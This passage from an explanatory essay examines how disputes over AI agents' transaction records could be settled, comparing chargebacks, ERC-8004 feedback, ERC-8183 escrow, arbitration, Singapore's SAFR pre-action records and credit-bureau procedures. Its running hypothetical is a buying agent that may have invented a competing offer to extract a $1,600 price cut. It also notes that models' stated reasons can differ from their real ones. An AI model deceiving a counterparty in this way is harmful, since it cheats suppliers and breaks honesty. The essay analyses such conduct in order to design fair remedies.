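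The FTC could overturn a refusal if it was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted. A platform with good lawyers could probably justify a demanding security rule under that test, even if the rule excluded most of its competitors. Still, a published rule that a competitor can challenge is better than an unexplained block.

### Agents registered in lenient countries

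An operator that fails one country's checks could register its agent in another. A country that charged $50 for each registration and attracted a million foreign agents would earn $50 million, while most victims of any fraud would live elsewhere. Shipping has a similar problem with flags of convenience, where owners register ships in countries with light rules.

Ports respond by inspecting foreign ships, and European port authorities rank flag states by how often inspectors detain their ships. Suppliers could treat agent registers the same way. If 4% of orders from agents on one register ended in fraud, compared with 0.2% on another, a supplier could ask agents on the first register to pay in advance. This would be unfair to the honest agents on that register, but it would encourage them to switch and give the register a reason to improve.

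A large market can also set conditions for entry. Warner's draft would require providers to register with the FTC before using the large platforms' interfaces, and it doesn't exempt foreign providers. A provider with no US assets might ignore a fine, but losing access to American customers would be harder to ignore. CyberScoop notes that the FTC couldn't stop platforms from dealing with providers it had removed from its list, so removal would cut off a provider's access only if the platforms chose to turn it away.

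## Who would decide disputes about a record

Someone has to decide what goes in the records when two parties disagree, no matter who keeps them. Suppose the valve supplier offers the manufacturer's agent 40 valves at $450 each. The agent replies that another supplier has offered the same valves for $410. The valve supplier matches that price and gives up $1,600. A month later, it hears from the other supplier that there was no such offer, and it files an entry against the agent for having "lied about a competing offer". The manufacturer, which operates the agent, denies that the agent lied.

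To judge the entry, someone would have to find out what the agent wrote, whether the other supplier made the offer, and whether anyone told the agent to invent one. The valve supplier has the messages, and the manufacturer has the agent's instructions and logs. The other supplier knows what it quoted, but it was competing for the same order and may not want to help.

| Procedure | Who decides | Main evidence | Appeal | Would later suppliers hear? |
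|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card chargeback | The banks, then the card network | The order, the delivery and the cardholder's permission | Limited | No |
| ERC-8004 feedback | Nobody | Whatever each side posts | None | Yes, but only the accusation and any reply |
| ERC-8183 escrow | An evaluator named in advance | The delivered work | None | Only if someone posts the outcome |
| Arbitration | An arbitrator, under rules the parties accepted | The contract, messages and witnesses | Very limited | Usually not |
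| Credit-bureau dispute | The bureau, after asking whoever reported the entry | Mostly the reporter's own files | A regulator or a court | Yes |

### Chargebacks

If the manufacturer paid by card, the usual procedure is a chargeback:

1. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, for example that the goods never arrived.
2. If the complaint fits one of the card network's categories, the bank takes the money back from the seller's bank.
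3. The seller can accept this or send evidence, such as a delivery receipt.
4. If the two banks still disagree, the card network can decide.

The valve supplier can't start a chargeback, because it isn't the cardholder. It also received exactly the price it had agreed to.

Suppose the supplier retaliates by shipping only 36 valves, about what the money would have bought at the original price. The manufacturer disputes the missing four and gets $1,640 back. The bank only has to compare an order for 40 valves with a delivery of 36. It doesn't have to ask how the price came to be $410, so the manufacturer wins even if its agent lied. Card networks also monitor merchants that attract many disputes, so the dispute hurts the supplier's record but not the agent's.

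The bank decides who keeps the money, and it can often do that without judging anyone's honesty. A seller may also give up a $40 dispute it could have won, because answering would cost more than $40. Chargeback results are therefore weak evidence of how either side behaved.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent would provide better evidence of what the cardholder allowed and what the agent ordered. Fourez writes that the parties to a dispute could check these details without exposing sensitive information outside the dispute. In the valve case, the signed statements would prove that the agent had permission to order 40 valves at $410, but nobody denies that. The statements cover the order and the payment, so they would probably not include the earlier message about a competing offer. If the evidence stays within the dispute, the next supplier won't see it either.

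EMVCo's draft framework (2026), released on September 1 and open for comment until September 30, proposes adding a shared record of what consumers have authorised. The parties to a card payment could register, look up and manage these permissions through Intent Services. This would help, for example, when an agent spends a monthly budget at several shops.

The services would work before, during and after a purchase, and the "post-transaction activities" EMVCo mentions could include disputes. But a shared record of what the buyer authorised doesn't show whether the agent told the seller the truth. EMVCo may later develop a standard way to mark payments that involve an agent, which could at least let banks count how often those payments end in disputes.

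### Replies without a ruling

The supplier could instead post its accusation on ERC-8004, which allows withdrawals and replies but has nobody to rule on disputes. Ethereum's earlier draft gives two examples of replies: an agent showing that it paid a refund, and a data company marking a rating as spam.

A reply to a rating doesn't change the agent's average, but withdrawing the rating does. Xiong and colleagues explain that the contract leaves withdrawn ratings out of the average. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has three ratings of 100 and a 0 from the valve supplier, for an average of 75. If the manufacturer replies with the other supplier's written quote, the average is still 75. It returns to 100 only if the valve supplier withdraws its rating, and a dishonest supplier could demand payment to do so.

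Someone who opens both files can weigh the two accounts, which later suppliers can't do with a chargeback. Software that reads only the average will miss the reply.

### An evaluator with the last word

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose an escrow procedure that does end in a decision:

1. The buyer creates a job, names an evaluator and sets a deadline.
2. The buyer and seller agree on a price, and the buyer pays it into a smart contract.
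3. The seller submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash.
4. The evaluator either approves the work, which releases the money to the seller, or rejects it, which refunds the buyer.
5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

The proposal has no arbitration, and a rejection is final. The evaluator can be an outside party, a program or the buyer itself. A dishonest buyer acting as its own evaluator could take delivery of the valves, let the deadline pass and get its money back. Crapis and colleagues recommend relying on the evaluator's reputation or a stake for valuable jobs.

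An honest evaluator might count the valves and test a few, but it would have no reason to investigate how the buyer got its price. Crapis and colleagues also suggest converting results into ERC-8004 feedback. An approved job would count in the seller's favour, and a rejected one might count against it. The closest thing to a complaint about a buyer is a mildly negative mark for letting a job expire without evaluating it. In the valve case, the supplier would get a good mark, and the agent that may have lied to it would get no mark at all.

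The evaluator also has to choose between approval and rejection, even when it can't tell which is right. In the discussion thread *ERC-8183*, developers debated a test-network job that an evaluator called AHM had approved. AHM had given the job a D grade and marked its own confidence as "insufficient", because the account it was assessing had no past transactions. One developer asked whether evaluators should be able to abstain. AHM's representative replied that an approval with published doubts is more useful than no verdict and that abstaining would let evaluators avoid improving their methods, and the developer agreed.

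ThoughtProof, which had submitted the job, then checked AHM's decision with its own method and found it sound. This happened on a test network, so nothing was at stake, but the party that won the first decision shouldn't decide a real appeal.

A yes-or-no decision makes sense for a payment because the money has to go to somebody, but a track record can leave the question open. If nobody can establish whether the other supplier made an offer, the entry should be marked unresolved or left out.

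In Crapis and colleagues' sample contract, an evaluator can earn a fee for approving a job but not for rejecting one, which gives it a reason to approve doubtful work. AHM's representative supported a plan to charge the same fee whether the evaluator approves or rejects the job.

In *ERC-8183*, another developer proposes replacing the single evaluator with three reviewers and following the majority. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain would be smaller if all three used the same AI model, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

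### Arbitration for agents

An arbitrator can read the messages, hear witnesses and ask for documents, so arbitration is better suited to deciding whether the agent lied. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes an open standard, launched in June 2026, that would make arbitration easier to set up. Before paying, the agent downloads the terms of the deal and checks that their hash matches the one the seller quoted. The hash goes into the payment record, and both sides keep a copy of the terms, which can name the governing law and the way to settle disputes. These records prove what the parties agreed to, but don't make the agreement enforceable.

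Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice* gives an invented example in which a hospital's agent buys a $185,000 MRI scanner and the manufacturer ships a cheaper model. A neutral company has kept verifiable records of the negotiation, including the model number. An arbitrator orders the manufacturer to deliver the right scanner or refund the price and pay $15,000 in damages.

Similar records would prove what the agent wrote about the $410 offer, but not whether the offer existed. The arbitrator could ask for the quote, and would probably be suspicious if the manufacturer couldn't produce it. But a supplier is unlikely to pay for full arbitration over $1,600.

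Arbitration is also usually private, so the supplier might win its money back without the next supplier hearing about the dispute. The terms of the deal could fix this by allowing the arbitrator to report any finding of dishonesty to a registry, though a buyer that planned to lie would prefer a supplier whose terms didn't allow it.

The supplier could also sue. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord over a similar lie, a false claim that someone else had offered a higher rent. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a paper, co-written by the association's president, which argues that applying existing law to agents will be costly and unpredictable. The association has an interest in that conclusion because it sells an alternative to the courts. Still, the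 cost alone would deter most suppliers from suing over $1,600.

Some developers want to automate the process. The Agentic Dispute Protocol, a draft hosted by the IETF (2025), defines standard formats for filing a dispute, submitting evidence and issuing a decision. Stone's *ADRP* (2026), an individual draft that no IETF group has adopted, proposes another protocol for disputes between agents. Proof of what an agent did doesn't show whether it followed its instructions (IETF, 2026). According to the same source, about 40% of disputes on Kleros, an online arbitration service that pays jurors, are about unclear specifications. The valve case could depend on wording too. If the manufacturer's agent wrote "we can get these for $410" when quoting an old price list, the supplier might have read that as a firm offer.

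The Sociable describes another option, GenLayer's Internet Court, where a group of AI validators settles disputes between agents. This might be cheap enough for a $1,600 case, but the validators couldn't force the other supplier to answer questions. The American Arbitration Association also has an AI arbitrator, but Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that it handles only two-party construction cases where the only evidence is documents.

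### A record of the agent's reasons

The valve case would be much easier to decide if the agent had recorded its evidence for the $410 offer before mentioning the offer. SAFR (*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*), the Singapore framework that Ant, Mastercard and Visa are building on, proposes such records for financial firms. Singapore's central bank developed it with those three companies and five others, including HSBC and JPMorganChase, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

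Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a system in which an agent must submit a structured record before it acts, stating what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. The system confirms the agent's identity and compares the proposed action with the firm's rules. It then blocks the action, sends it to a human, allows it, or allows it but flags it for review. It records each decision in a log that nobody can change without leaving a trace.

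If the manufacturer used a similar system for negotiations, the record might include "Tell the supplier about a competing offer of $410. Evidence: quote received on May 4." An investigator could then ask for the quote. If the evidence field had been empty, the system could have stopped the message before it caused a dispute.

SAFR's records are evidence for someone else to judge. The agent supplies its own reasons, and an AI model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones. The operator keeps the log and SAFR gives the supplier no right to see it, so the supplier would need a contract or a court order. SAFR isn't regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it doesn't set out what supervisors expect or predict future rules.

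### Lessons from credit reports

Credit bureaus have decades of experience with disputed entries. In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives individuals a procedure for challenging them:

1. A lender that refuses credit because of a report has to tell the applicant and name the bureau that supplied it.
2. The applicant can get a copy of the report and dispute an entry for free.
3. The bureau passes the dispute to whoever reported the entry, and usually has 30 days to investigate.
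4. The bureau has to correct or delete anything that it finds inaccurate or can't verify.
5. If the entry stays, the applicant can add a short statement giving their side.

Most negative entries also have to come off the report after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten.

Errors are still common in credit reports. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, 1,001 people went through their credit reports with expert help, and about 26% found at least one error that might matter. After they filed disputes, 21% of the whole group got a correction, 13% saw a credit score change, and about 5% had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. Each person had many entries, so the error rate per entry was much lower.

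The commission later contacted 121 people whose disputes hadn't been fully resolved in their favour. Nearly 70% still believed that some of the information was wrong. They may have been mistaken, but they had reason to doubt the investigations, because for years the bureaus reduced many disputes to a short code and asked the lender whether its own entry was correct. A registry that handled the valve entry this way would ask the supplier whether it stood by its accusation, and the supplier would confirm it.

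Several rules would work well for disputes about an agent's record. A supplier that turns down an agent because of its record could tell the operator which registry supplied the entry. The registry could investigate disputed entries by a fixed deadline and remove any it couldn't verify. It could also delete old entries, whereas software that reads ERC-8004 could only hide them.

Other features would need to change. Thirty days is a long time to investigate an agent that makes 50 deals a day, because it would make 1,500 more before the investigation ended. Seven years is also a long time to keep a finding about software. If the operator replaced the model every four months, the agent would be on its 22nd model when the entry expired.

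If disputes were free, an operator's software could automatically challenge every bad entry, and an overwhelmed registry would have to delete true complaints that it had no time to verify. A supplier's software could file false complaints just as easily. A $50 fee for each complaint or challenge, refunded to whoever wins, would make mass filing expensive without deterring many people with a good case.

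Credit reports also mostly contain facts that a lender can look up, such as whether a payment was late. Whether an agent lied is harder to establish, so errors would probably be more common in an agent registry. The Act protects individuals, not companies like the pump manufacturer, so businesses would need a new law or a contract to get similar rights.

### A fair procedure for the valve entry

The manufacturer should get notice and the supporting messages as soon as the supplier files its complaint. Sending them requires a working address for the operator. Drake's central registry doesn't hold one, so under that design the agent's registrar would have to forward the notice.

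The manufacturer would then have perhaps ten days to reply. It could produce the other supplier's quote, explain what the agent had meant, or admit that the agent made a mistake. Until someone decided the case, the registry would mark the entry as disputed or hide it.

The standard of proof should depend on what a mistake would cost. If the only question is who gets the $1,600, a wrong decision costs the loser $1,600 either way, so the decision-maker can side with whoever is more likely to be right. A public finding of dishonesty can do more damage. Suppose it would cost an honest manufacturer $20,000 in lost business, while a true finding would save later suppliers $8,000 (five price cuts of $1,600). If p is the chance that the agent lied, publishing the finding does more good than harm when

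p × $8,000 > (1 − p) × $20,000

which means that p has to exceed about 71%. If the decision-maker thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent lied, it should award the supplier its $1,600 and leave the agent's record alone.

Whoever loses a dispute should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision, especially if new evidence turns up, such as an email from the other supplier. If the appeal succeeds, the correction has to reach everyone who saw the finding. US credit bureaus can send corrections to recent recipients because they keep a list of who asked for each report. For agents, such a list would show who was considering doing business with whom. A registry could avoid keeping one by issuing signed summaries that expire after a day. Suppliers would then get the corrected version the next time they checked.

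How long a finding should last depends on what caused the lie. If the agent invented the offer on its own, the finding is weaker evidence of how it will behave once the operator has replaced the model and tested the new one. If a manager told it to lie, replacing the model doesn't fix the problem, and the finding should stay on the record longer, perhaps three years.

The cause should also determine whose record the finding goes on. If the manufacturer ordered the lie, the finding belongs on the manufacturer's record, as with the bearings fraud, so that renaming the agent doesn't remove it. If the agent invented the offer without instructions, the finding should go on the agent's record, with the operator and model version noted.

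One such case is weak evidence against the model, because the instructions or a corrupted memory could also have caused it. But suppose agents invent competing offers in 1% of negotiations on average, and investigators find 30 cases in 1,000 negotiations by agents using one model. The average rate would produce about ten, so a warning about the model would be justified, even for operators whose agents have clean records.

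Often, nobody will be able to tell whether the lie came from an instruction, the model or an attacker. The finding should then go on the operator's record by default, because the operator controls the logs that could show otherwise. This would be hard on a small operator if an attacker hijacked its agent and left no trace. But if unexplained lies went on nobody's record, a dishonest operator could protect itself by deleting its logs.
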